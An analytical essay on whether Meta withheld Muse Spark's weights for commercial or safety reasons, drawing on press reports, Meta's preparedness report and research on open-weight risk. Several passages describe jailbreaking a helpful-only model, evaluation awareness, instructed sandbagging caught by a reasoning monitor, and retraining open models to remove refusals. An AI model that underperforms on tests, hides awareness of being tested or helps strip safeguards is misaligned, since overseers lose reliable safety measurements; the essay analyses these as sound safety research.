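In July 2025, Wang and other leaders of Meta's new lab were already discussing a switch to a closed model. Meta had only just begun the rebuild that led to Muse Spark, so a safety warning about that model could not have prompted the discussion. If Meta's leaders wanted a closed model before they had one that was dangerous to release, their first reasons were probably commercial.

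Meta was spending heavily on AI, rivals had built on the models it gave away, and its latest models had done poorly. If these commercial pressures explain the decision, Meta would have withheld Muse Spark's weights even if its testers had found no safety problems.

### Who doubts Meta's stated reason

The technology columnist Siegler, in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, came close to calling the safety language a cover. He went through Zuckerberg's July 2025 memo line by line, and his comment on the passage about openness began "Bye bye open source." He was sarcastic about Meta's reason: "Why? Safety of course." He found it weird that safety hadn't mattered when much of the industry objected to the first Llama releases. He also thought the memo was meant to change the subject before an earnings call, because he saw the new superintelligence effort as in effect an admission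 that Llama had largely failed.

The inconsistency Siegler points to is real, but it has an innocent explanation. The early Llama models were much weaker, and Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that a change in capability could make him stop releasing weights. Siegler also wrote more than eight months before Muse Spark came out, so he was judging a general statement, not the biological test results Wang later cited.

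In om.co's *Decoding Zuck's Superintelligence Memo* (2025), the journalist Om Malik called the memo "a positioning document in the AI arms race". He noted that Zuckerberg's earlier manifestos had each coincided with a major threat to the company, and thought Zuckerberg was exaggerating how close superintelligence was for competitive reasons. Malik did not discuss the memo's sentences about safety. But Zuckerberg had tied his safety concerns to superintelligence, so if he was exaggerating how close it was, he was also exaggerating how soon Meta would face those concerns.

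Other writers observed only that closing the model made business sense. The Decoder wrote that Meta's spending on infrastructure and talent "has to start paying for itself eventually". The Next Web (2026) described a closed model as economic relief for a company investing so much. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published two days before the Muse Spark launch, predicted that Meta would be open enough to win over developers but closed where its biggest models gave it an edge. All of this could be true even if Meta was also worried about misuse. In *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, the software engineer Osmani wrote that competitive, safety and regulatory pressures all pushed Meta toward caution, and he called the closure defensible.

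### What Meta had spent

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) says Meta then offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including stock. Meta also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure.

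According to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), Meta said in October 2025 that its capital spending for the year would be between $70 billion and $72 billion, against annual sales of more than $160 billion. It also announced a $27 billion deal with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to fund and develop Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana.

Investors wanted to know what they would get for this spending. Meta's shares were lagging the rest of the technology sector, and analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets wrote in November that the company had started the year as an AI winner but now faced more questions about its return on investment. Meta could argue that free models helped it indirectly, by attracting developers whose improvements it could use, but income from paying customers is much easier to show in a quarterly report.

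Meta had also funded Llama by itself. Siegler wrote in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* that Meta had apparently asked other companies to contribute and none had agreed. They had little reason to pay for a model they could download for free.

CNBC's sources called Llama 4's weak reception a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's change of course. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the open-source approach lost momentum inside Meta after Llama 4's disappointing results.

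### Selling access

Meta opened its API to developers in July 2026, which let it charge outside businesses for using its best model. Its announcement quoted executives at Replit and Cline, which make coding tools, and at Box, which stores and manages companies' files. Replit's chief executive praised the service for being compatible with OpenAI's, which makes it easier for developers to switch between the two.

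Publishing the weights would have made this business harder. In a hypothetical example, a batch of requests costs Meta $1 in computing, and Meta charges $2 and uses the difference to recover what it spent on training. A hosting company that downloaded the weights would have no training costs to recover, so it could charge $1.20, still make a profit and take Meta's customers.

Meta could have protected some of its API revenue by releasing the weights under a license that restricted that kind of resale, as Muse Spark Open's license later did. But it would have had to find and pursue violators, possibly in countries where the license was hard to enforce, and it could not have charged customers who ran the model privately on their own machines.

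### Rivals that built on Llama

In early 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that drew wide attention. According to CNBC's sources, some people at Meta were upset that R1 incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture, and this strengthened the view inside the company that it should overhaul its open-source strategy.

Accounts differ on what DeepSeek took from Llama. Siegler suggested that DeepSeek may have distilled Llama, meaning that it trained its own model to imitate Llama's answers. The Next Web reported that DeepSeek had built a family of smaller R1 variants on Llama and on Qwen, an open-weights family from Alibaba. The second account is better supported, because DeepSeek published those variants with "Llama" or "Qwen" in their names. To make the Llama variants, however, DeepSeek trained Llama to imitate R1. Llama was therefore a ready-made base for some of DeepSeek's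 smaller models, but it wasn't the source of R1's reasoning ability.

At least one other Chinese company built on Llama before DeepSeek did. DIGITIMES reports that 01.AI, a startup founded by Kai-Fu Lee, drew criticism in 2023 and 2024 for not fully disclosing that it had used Llama in training.

Still, Meta published Llama so that others would build on it, and it must have expected some of them to be competitors. It also released the Llama 4 weights in April 2025, after R1 came out. So anger about R1 was not enough by itself to make Meta stop releasing weights, although Llama 4 may have been too close to release for Meta to change its plans.

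Releasing Muse Spark's weights would have given rivals more to copy, because Meta's new training methods needed much less computing power. Meta attributed those savings to changes in the model's architecture, training procedure and data selection. Anyone who downloads the weights can see the architecture but not the procedure or the data, so rivals would have learned some of what Meta had spent nine months working out, but probably not most of it.

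### What had changed since 2024

Zuckerberg had already argued against the commercial case for closing models in his July 2024 letter on open source. He wrote that releasing Llama didn't "undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", as it would for closed providers, because Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models (Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that AI would stay so competitive that releasing any one model would not give away a massive advantage over the next best ones (quoted in Engadget).

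The argument that giving models away didn't threaten Meta's revenue held only while the company had no plans to sell access to them. Nothing outside Meta forced it to sell access, but once it chose to, giving the model away did threaten revenue. Zuckerberg could still have been sincere in 2024, when the Llama models were a sideline for a company that made its money from advertising. By 2026, Meta had spent so much on AI that its investors expected the models to earn something.

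His argument about competitive advantage should have stayed valid for longer. The companies whose models outscored Muse Spark had little to gain from its weights, but developers further down the rankings had more. Muse Spark scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than GLM-5.1, a leading Chinese model, and downloading the weights would have let the makers of such models study and build on a better model than their own.

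Meta's position had also changed. In 2024 it was trying to make Llama an industry standard, and giving the model away was a cheap way to win users from companies that charged. Siegler, who thought a closed model might be the right move, argued that this plan had not worked. Meta was paying to develop the models while letting others build businesses on them, and the help it expected from outside developers hadn't put Llama ahead of its rivals.

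### What insiders told reporters

In July 2025 the New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Wang and a small group at his lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open-source model, and developing a closed model instead. OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* reproduces the passage. Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because it performed poorly in internal tests, according to Business Ghana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a reprint of TechCrunch's article about the Times report.

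Poor performance is a good reason to drop Behemoth, but it doesn't explain why the group wanted a closed replacement. A spokesperson replied that Meta's position on open source was "unchanged", and that it would keep releasing leading open models while training a mix of open and closed ones. The statement, which Siegler quotes, did not mention safety, but Zuckerberg did in his memo later that month.

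CNBC and Bloomberg reported in December on a model codenamed Avocado, which Wang's team was building for release in early 2026. Avocado was very probably Muse Spark, since the team and timing match. CNBC's unnamed sources said Avocado could be proprietary, and they described the frustration over R1 and the shock of Llama 4. CNBC also cited its July report that leaders of the new lab had favored a more powerful closed model. The article quotes Zuckerberg's warning about openness from the July memo, but it does not report that its sources gave safety as a reason. Meta replied that training was on schedule and did not address whether it would release the weights.

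Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was shifting the company's focus to a model that customers would pay to use. People familiar with the plans said Meta might launch Avocado as a closed model, which it could control tightly and sell access to. So Meta was considering charging for the model at least four months before it launched Muse Spark.

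These reports are the best evidence for the commercial explanation, because the people quoted had some knowledge of Meta's plans and most of the reasons they gave were about business. But these sources were anonymous and may have had their own aims. Siegler suspected that some of the July leaks came from people inside Meta who wanted to stop the change. Someone with that aim would have had good reason to stress commercial reasons and leave out concerns about misuse. The sources may also not have known what the safety testers were finding.

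The Axios report of April 2026 is harder to explain by commercial motives alone. Two days before the launch, its sources said Meta wanted both to keep some pieces proprietary and to make sure the new models didn't add new levels of safety risk before it released open versions. They also said Wang had indicated that some of the largest new models would stay proprietary. A policy based on size would apply whatever the safety tests found, so it looks more like a business rule than a safety threshold, although the largest models are also likely to be the most dangerous.

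### Model size and European law

Zuckerberg may have had Behemoth in mind when he told investors that some models were becoming too big for most people to use. A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it quickly. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights would take up about 1,630 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or about 410 gigabytes at four bits, which is still far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. Meta says only 42 billion of the weights are active at any one step, which reduces the calculation required but not the memory.

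Size is a poor explanation for the April decision, however. Kahn quotes Meta describing the original Muse Spark as "small and fast by design". Even Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, so a small business could run it.

Hobbyists and most universities couldn't run a much larger model, so well-funded companies, including Meta's rivals, would be best placed to use its weights. The argument about size is therefore partly an argument about competition, a connection Zuckerberg also made on the earnings call.

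European law gave Meta little reason to publish the weights. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source general-purpose models from some of the documentation requirements in Article 53. But as Constantin pointed out, the exemption doesn't apply to models that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the amount that automatically brings a model under version 2 of Meta's framework. A frontier model such as Muse Spark would probably not have qualified even if Meta had published its weights.

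The EU AI Act's documentation requirement isn't a reason to withhold the weights, because Meta would owe the same documentation for a closed model of equal ability. The Act does give Meta another possible reason, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the models' dangers, which is harder once strangers can retrain a copy. But this legal concern is mostly the same as the safety concern, with the added risk of fines.

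Releasing weights also creates a copyright risk. Anyone who has the weights can freely search the model for passages it memorized from books or articles, and a publisher could use the results in court. A closed model is harder to search this way. Meta's lawyers would have had reason to worry about this, but CNBC did not report that its sources mentioned either copyright or European law.

### An incentive is not proof of a motive

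Withholding weights almost always protects something valuable, so that benefit alone does not prove a commercial motive. A company that withheld a model because its tests found a danger would usually benefit too. Meta had also published its models for years when it could have tried to charge for them, so it did not simply choose whatever would bring in revenue soonest.

Closing the model also had a commercial cost. Osmani called Meta's history of releasing open weights one of its best assets and reported that many developers felt the closure as a loss. He thought releasing even a slightly weaker open model alongside the closed one would earn Meta a lot of goodwill among them. Meta's executives could have decided to publish the weights for business reasons alone.

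The July 2025 discussions are strong evidence that some leaders wanted a closed model before they had any safety finding about Muse Spark. They are weaker evidence about the final decision, which Zuckerberg still had to approve. In December, the reporters' sources still said that Avocado "could" or "may" be closed. If Meta had not yet decided, the warning that Wang described from early training could have been the deciding factor.

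The revenue argument is also weaker for Meta than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend far more on customers paying for their models. Advertising made up most of Meta's sales and was growing by more than 20% a year, according to CNBC. Semafor's *Meta pursues muddled AI strategy* argued in June 2026 that Meta had no business-software operation comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's and didn't seem to want to become a cloud provider. Osmani noted that Meta set low prices when it started selling access. It may have wanted to build a customer base first, but little suggests that it urgently needed the income.

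Meta also wasn't selling access to Muse Spark to the public when it launched the model in April. Only selected partners could use the API, and Kahn observed that this made the model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. A company chiefly interested in API revenue would have opened the service to everyone as soon as it could, though the service may not have been ready.

Meta had a commercial reason to keep the weights even if it never sold access to the model. Axios's sources said Wang saw OpenAI and Anthropic turning toward governments and businesses while Meta concentrated on consumers. Meta was putting Muse Spark into its own free apps, where it earns money by holding people's attention and selling advertisements, so it depended less on selling the model. But if it had published the weights, a competing app could have offered the same assistant.

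## Whether a risk threshold was applied to Muse Spark's weights

Meta had commercial reasons to withhold Muse Spark's weights regardless of what its testers found. The safety explanation would be much stronger if those testers had also assessed the risk of releasing the weights for download and found it too high. Meta published its ratings and test results for the model in April 2026, but they apply to the model's use in the Meta AI app.

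### What Meta published in 2025

Meta adopted its first framework in February 2025, five months before Zuckerberg's memo, so a "high" rating could in principle have prompted his caution about open source. The models most likely to have received that rating were the two Llama 4 models, whose weights Meta released in April, and Behemoth, a larger model that Meta had trained but not released.

Meta does not appear to have published a critical, high or moderate rating for any of the three. It did publish a model card for Llama 4, which briefly describes how Meta trained and tested the models. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, quotes the card's finding that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". Testers had tried to use them to automate cyberattacks and to find and exploit security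 flaws. The card also describes adversarial testing on chemical and biological weapons, but the passage preserved by ConductAtlas gives no rating.

Stanford CRFM gave Meta credit for disclosing its risk thresholds but not its risk evaluations, because Meta described a residual-risk assessment without publishing the results. Outsiders therefore could not see how Meta rated the model's risk against those thresholds.

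Meta did not break any promise by not publishing the ratings. In version 1.1 of its framework, it promised to share information through model cards and research papers, and it did not commit to preparedness reports until version 2. The lack of published ratings is therefore weak evidence that nobody made them.

In 2025, Meta published a preparedness report for Code World Model, a research model for programming whose weights it released that September. Testers compared it with existing open models, found it less capable in the dangerous areas, and concluded that the weights were safe to publish. So Meta knew how to assess and report on an open release months before Muse Spark.

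None of this connects the July memo to a risk rating. The findings Meta published that year supported release. An unpublished result for Behemoth could have worried Zuckerberg, but reporters' sources attributed that model's delay to poor performance.

### How Meta rated Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated April 28, 2026, twenty days after the launch. Meta had already described the report in its launch-day post, so the reason for the later date is unclear. Some of the wording may have been written after the decision it explains.

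Before safeguards, Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological threats and moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control. After safeguards, it rated all three moderate or lower. The table compares some of the main results, as percentages, with those of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time. A dash means Meta gave no score.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
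|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (solving problems in virus experiments) | 49.7 | 49.5 | – | 46.9 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens) | 55.7 | 63.0 | – | 64.3 |
| BioDesign Tools (using specialist biology software) | 46.2 | 58.5 | – | 59.5 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges, one attempt) | 65.4 | – | 93.0 | – |
| CyberGym (triggering flaws in real software) | 43.5 | – | 66.6 | – |
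| MLE-bench (medals in machine-learning contests) | 15.8 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| BioTIER (refusing dangerous biology requests) | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |

Muse Spark's biology results were strong but not exceptional among leading models. It scored well above human experts on the virology test, level with GPT-5.4. Meta also described it as on par with or better than its peers on four of the five BioDesign tasks, which is generous, since GPT-5.4 scored higher on all five.

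Ordinary biologists also need these skills, so high scores don't establish that a model would help an attacker. Meta therefore worked with Faculty, an AI company, on 44 tasks based on the obstacles that usually stop people from making or using a chemical or biological weapon. The testers used a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which lacked the training that teaches a model to refuse, and added a jailbreak to overcome the remaining refusals. They scored up to ten answers per task against experts' marking schemes. Meta called the result "possibly enabling" if the answers averaged at least half the available points.

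Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as attack planning. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the answers and agreed that the unprotected model could lower barriers for attackers.

It is hard to say how much real danger these scores represent. Meta acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tasks, the marking and the score at which a model becomes useful to an attacker. Its account of the biological tests includes no uplift study. On the other hand, the model was tested without internet access or other tools, so the scores may understate what it could do. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a weapons scenario. "High risk" therefore meant that testers had not shown that the model was safe. That is a sensible standard for weapons of this kind, but it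 does not prove that the model was dangerous.

Muse Spark may also have recognized that some of the tests were tests. Apollo Research, an independent firm that studies deceptive behavior in AI, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. But in the chemical and biological tests, at most about 2% of the model's answers mentioned a suspicion of being tested. When testers warned the model that it would be shut down immediately if it showed dangerous knowledge, its scores fell by about four percentage points on average. This is a reason to treat the biology results as slightly low, which does not weaken the high rating.

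### The alarms that Wang listed

Wang reportedly said Muse Spark had triggered safety checks in biochemistry, cyber capabilities and loss of control. Only biochemistry ended in a high rating, but Meta's testing procedure suggests how the other two could also have triggered checks.

Muse Spark scored 79.0% on Cybench when allowed ten attempts, above the 75% at which version 2 requires harder tests. Irregular, a security company, then had the model attempt ten simulated attacks, each spread across several networked machines. Muse Spark got into some of the machines but never completed an attack, and Meta rated it moderate or lower.

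Something similar may have happened with loss of control. Testers told Muse Spark to do badly on dangerous biology and chemistry questions while answering general questions normally. Its scores fell by about 32 percentage points on the dangerous questions and by less than one point on the rest. Meta lists this ability among the checkpoints that lead to further testing, because a model that can underperform on purpose could make safety tests unreliable. But a separate program that read the model's reasoning detected more than 90% of these attempts, and Muse Spark's machine-learning skill was well below the level Meta considered worrying.

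Wang's list is consistent with the ratings if he meant early warnings. It would be misleading as a list of reasons for withholding the weights, because Meta says further testing had largely resolved two of the three concerns, at least for the app.

### What the high rating decided

Because of the high rating, Meta could not put Muse Spark into Meta AI until it had safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to deter people who kept trying, and monitored users' activity over time. It switched on the chemical and biological safeguards before testing early versions on a small share of users. This fits Wang's statement that the concern arose early in training.

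The best evidence that the refusals worked came from BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous pathogens and techniques. Meta AI refused 98.0% of them, and more than 90% under each of five standard jailbreaks. Both results were far above the illustrative criteria in version 2. Meta concluded, "We therefore release Muse Spark as the underlying model of Meta AI."

The threshold clearly affected what Meta did, but its recorded effect was to require safeguards before the app launched, not to keep the weights private.

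The 98.0% figure is also weaker evidence about the weights than it seems, because Meta measured it on Meta AI, the complete service, including the safeguards on Meta's servers. Meta gave no matching BioTIER figure for the model alone. It did publish both figures for requests to manipulate someone in a simulated scam. Muse Spark complied with 68.8% of these requests without those safeguards and at most 0.4% inside Meta AI.

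That gap may not hold for biology, and the safeguards on Meta's servers did not help in every test. In one, an AI attacker adapted its approach over several turns to get help with crimes and other prohibited activities. It succeeded on 52.0% of requests to Meta AI, compared with 44.6% to the model alone, because Meta's instructions for the product had made the model more willing to comply. A downloaded copy could therefore have been much less safe than the app or only somewhat less safe, and nobody could tell which without testing it.

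### Meta did not assess a download

Meta's testers did not try to fine-tune Muse Spark for harmful purposes because, Meta explained, they assumed "a user without access to model weights". Since the published assessment was based on the assumption of closed deployment, it can't be cited as the source of the decision to keep the model closed.

Before rating the risk of releasing the weights for download, Meta would have had to run the retraining tests in version 2. These tests could have changed the cybersecurity rating as well as the biological one, since a model that fails to complete an attack might succeed after someone trains it on similar attacks.

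Meta also deferred a full study of whether the model could help well-equipped experts develop new types of biological weapon, and concentrated on the spread of known types. It suspected that Muse Spark posed similar risks in both areas, but planned to investigate the first only when a later deployment required it. Its reason was that the model was available through Meta's own products "without an API". Selected partners did have a private API preview at launch, which Meta may have counted as a separate, limited deployment.

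Meta's summary of the risks, its account of who approved the launch, and its chapters on the three catastrophic dangers do not mention an open release that failed. The other chapters cover jailbreaks, the model's behavior and ordinary content rules, and none is devoted to releasing weights.

In the most suggestive passage, Meta wrote that its review with legal, policy, risk and compliance staff "resulted in alignment on deployment scope". Perhaps someone proposed publishing the weights and the risk staff objected, but it is equally possible that everyone approved an app-only launch that executives had already chosen. Elsewhere in the report, Meta said it was strengthening the model's defenses "ahead of API release", so at least by late April its staff were preparing for wider access that would keep the weights on Meta's servers.

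Meta published no finding that connects Muse Spark's rating to the decision not to release the model's weights openly, although a high rating makes an open release hard to justify.

### Would a separate test have been pointless?

However, Meta had already tested a model close to what an attacker would get by retraining downloaded weights. This helpful-only version of Muse Spark lacked most of the refusal training, and its answers were the main reason for the high rating. A competent tester could quickly conclude that if a retrained copy resembled this version, Meta's framework would forbid the release.

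Details of the testing strengthen the reply. The helpful-only version still refused a noticeable share of dangerous requests, but testers overcame most of those refusals by rewriting the model's standing instructions, which anyone running a downloaded copy can also do. Filtering the training data would probably not have helped either, since the helpful-only version was presumably trained on the same filtered data and still received a high rating.

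The reply is probably right that the April model would have failed. But testers would have had to judge what resources an attacker would need, and whether the model was still a material factor in an attack when other open models could give similar help. Careful testers could disagree on both questions, so a written assessment could have reached a different conclusion.

Meta could have reported even an obvious failure in one sentence, saying that it had considered an open release and that the unprotected model's rating ruled it out. Its report of more than 150 pages includes tests of Muse Spark as an autonomous agent using outside tools. Meta AI did not offer this at the April launch, but Meta ran the tests to prepare for later deployments. It chose not to include open weights among the future uses it studied.

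More importantly, the reply shows only that the threshold would have blocked an open release if anyone had proposed one. The testers could have written the same report whether Meta's executives gave up on open weights because of commercial plans or because of an early warning about biological risk.

### Wang's two roles

Meta identified the key decision-makers on Muse Spark's ratings by title, as the Chief AI Officer, who was Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Wang therefore helped decide the rating of a model that his lab had built. The lab's preparedness team and Meta's AI security staff wrote the report. Apollo Research and Irregular ran some of the tests, but Meta does not say that any outside body approved a rating.

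Wang was one of the two people responsible for the rating, so he would have known whether it came up when Meta decided what to do with the weights. But in July 2025, before Muse Spark existed, he had reportedly discussed moving to a closed model, so he had reasons to prefer that outcome regardless of the test results.

His two roles give him conflicting incentives over the risk rating. A lab head who wants to launch an app quickly would prefer a low rating, because a high one means more safeguards and work, while one who wants to keep a model closed might welcome a high rating as a respectable reason. Meta's testers reported a high rating and published the results behind it, including unflattering comparisons with rival models, so there is little sign that anyone adjusted the rating to speed up the launch.

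The rating also doesn't look like an excuse invented to justify withholding the weights. If Wang had wanted the risk process to provide an excuse, the preparedness report was the natural place for it, and he had the authority to have it included. But he is first reported to have linked the rating to the withheld weights in a May interview, about two weeks after the date on the report.

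## Whether publishing the weights would have added danger

In April 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark to the public in its Meta AI app, so the safety explanation holds only if downloadable weights would have been more dangerous than the app. Withholding the weights protected nobody if attackers could have got as much help from the app or from another company's open model.

Meta did not test a retrained copy of Muse Spark, so the evidence comes mostly from other developers' models and from a comparison that Meta published for a different purpose.

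### What a download leaves behind

Meta backs up the model's refusals in the Meta AI app with screening software and the threat of closing users' accounts. It also looks for patterns in users' activity over long periods, which matters because an attacker can split a project into questions that each look like homework. Meta can also fix weaknesses it missed. Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in the app before launch.

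None of this protects a downloaded copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the remaining risk of an open model depends largely on whether its safety training survives retraining, which it often doesn't. They recommend setting danger thresholds at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones.

Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI has little commercial reason to argue for stricter treatment of open models, so its agreement is more credible than the same argument from a company that sells access to closed models.

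Retraining a large model takes skill and money, and Meta's framework lets testers take that into account. But this difficulty gives less protection than it seems to, because only one group has to do the retraining. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the result, which people without those skills can then download.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights misses the real problem. Researchers used OpenAI's retraining service for customers to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. Such services do carry that risk, but Meta assumed in its April assessment that users could not retrain Muse Spark. A company that runs a retraining service can also inspect what customers submit and withdraw the resulting model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists secure fine-tuning, monitoring, screening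 of answers and the power to revoke access among the safeguards that become unenforceable once the weights are public.

### OpenAI's test of a retrained model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it ran the kind of test that Meta did not. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained a copy of the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while its general ability held up. They then gave one version further training in biology, with access to a web browser, and trained another on 264 hacking challenges.

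The biology version improved substantially. On written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the retrained one outscored human experts. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser.

The hacking version's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that training in hacking did not fix.

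For Muse Spark, this suggests that the 98.0% refusal rate Meta measured in its app is very weak evidence of how a determined attacker's copy would behave. It also suggests that biology was a bigger obstacle to publishing the weights than cybersecurity, where Meta had rated the model moderate or lower.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before publishing gpt-oss the company asked whether attackers could retrain it to reach OpenAI's "High" danger level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

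Muse Spark would probably have failed the first of those tests, because Meta rated it high risk without giving it extra biology training. The two companies define "high" differently, but both definitions concern real help toward making a weapon. The answer to the second question is much less clear.

OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, so its conclusion deserves some caution. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model known to have had retraining tests of this kind reported before release. So Meta's omission was ordinary, even among companies that did publish their weights.

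### Whether filtering could have made a download safe

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For the filtered models, they removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology, roughly 8% of the main training data. In one version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless.

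The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards the researchers added after training. The filtering did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses in the study withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. O'Brien and colleagues worked with small models and used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so their result may not carry over to a model as capable as Muse Spark.

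OpenAI had less success. For gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not halved that text. OpenAI probably had less success because it removed material less thoroughly, since a model can still learn a subject well from half the available text.

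Newer methods may do better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that the advantage of filtering over a leading method of making a trained model forget grew with model size, reaching about tenfold at 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing a subject during training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone.

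Both studies used ordinary medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. They therefore show that developers can make a subject hard to relearn, but not that developers can remove weapons-related biology while leaving medicine intact, which Meta would have needed to do for an assistant that gives health advice.

Any filtering Meta did of Muse Spark's training data wasn't enough to prevent the high rating. Filtering works only before or during the main training, so Meta could not have added a thorough filter to the finished model in April. It would have had to retrain much of the model, publish a weaker one or withhold the weights.

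### The help that open models already gave

An attacker with Muse Spark's weights could probably have got help that Meta AI would refuse. But other companies had already published the weights of capable models, so publishing Muse Spark's would have added danger, known as marginal risk, only to the extent that it offered attackers something those models did not.

The best evidence is in Meta's preparedness report. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on 44 "bottleneck" tasks, which cover obstacles to making or using a chemical or biological weapon. The table shows how many tasks each model answered well enough for Meta to rate the answers at least "possibly enabling". Model C has smaller totals because Meta left out some tasks that the model refused.

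| Tasks | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 (50.0%) | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Operational execution | 12 of 13 (92%) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

Muse Spark scored two tasks higher than the strongest open model on chemical tasks, one lower on biological tasks and the same on operational tasks. With so few tasks, differences this small could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that someone who wanted help with a weapon in April 2026 could already have downloaded a model about as useful as Muse Spark.

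The comparison may even overstate Muse Spark's capabilities relative to the open models. Meta used a version of its own model without refusal training, but tested the open models as their developers had released them, with a jailbreak to get past refusals. Retraining might have improved model A's results.

The open models also refused far fewer dangerous requests. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 21.2% of those in BioTIER and DeepSeek-R1 refused 13.3%, so an attacker had little need to retrain either model.

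This is a serious objection to the safety explanation, and Meta's framework does not answer it, though Meta had chosen a different baseline. The framework includes a catastrophic outcome only if nobody can achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". The availability of a similar open model therefore doesn't take biological weapons outside the framework, but it could still affect a tester's judgment of whether Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack.

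### Why similar scores do not settle it

The bottleneck scores are a crude measure. An answer that earned half the available points counted the same as a nearly perfect one, so two models could tie while one gave much better help. On the operational tasks, both leading models scored close to the maximum, so the scores could show little difference between them. Meta also used model A to grade every answer, including model A's own. Experts provided the grading instructions, but a model may still score answers that resemble its own too highly.

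Muse Spark had a larger lead on other tests. It scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 41.6% for Kimi K2.5. On a similar test of molecular biology, it scored 54.4% against Kimi's 45.1%. The gap was only about two points on practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Meta didn't say whether Kimi K2.5 was one of its three unnamed models, so these results can't be combined with the bottleneck scores.

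The bottleneck tasks also didn't cover everything that might matter. Meta ran them without tools and called the results a lower bound. It postponed a full study of new types of biological weapon, so there is no comparison for experts who might try to make one. Wallace and colleagues add that models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to run or retrain. Meta described Muse Spark as small and fast, which could have made it more convenient for an attacker than a larger model with the same score.

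A high score also doesn't establish that a model helps anyone in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that mimic virus production. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

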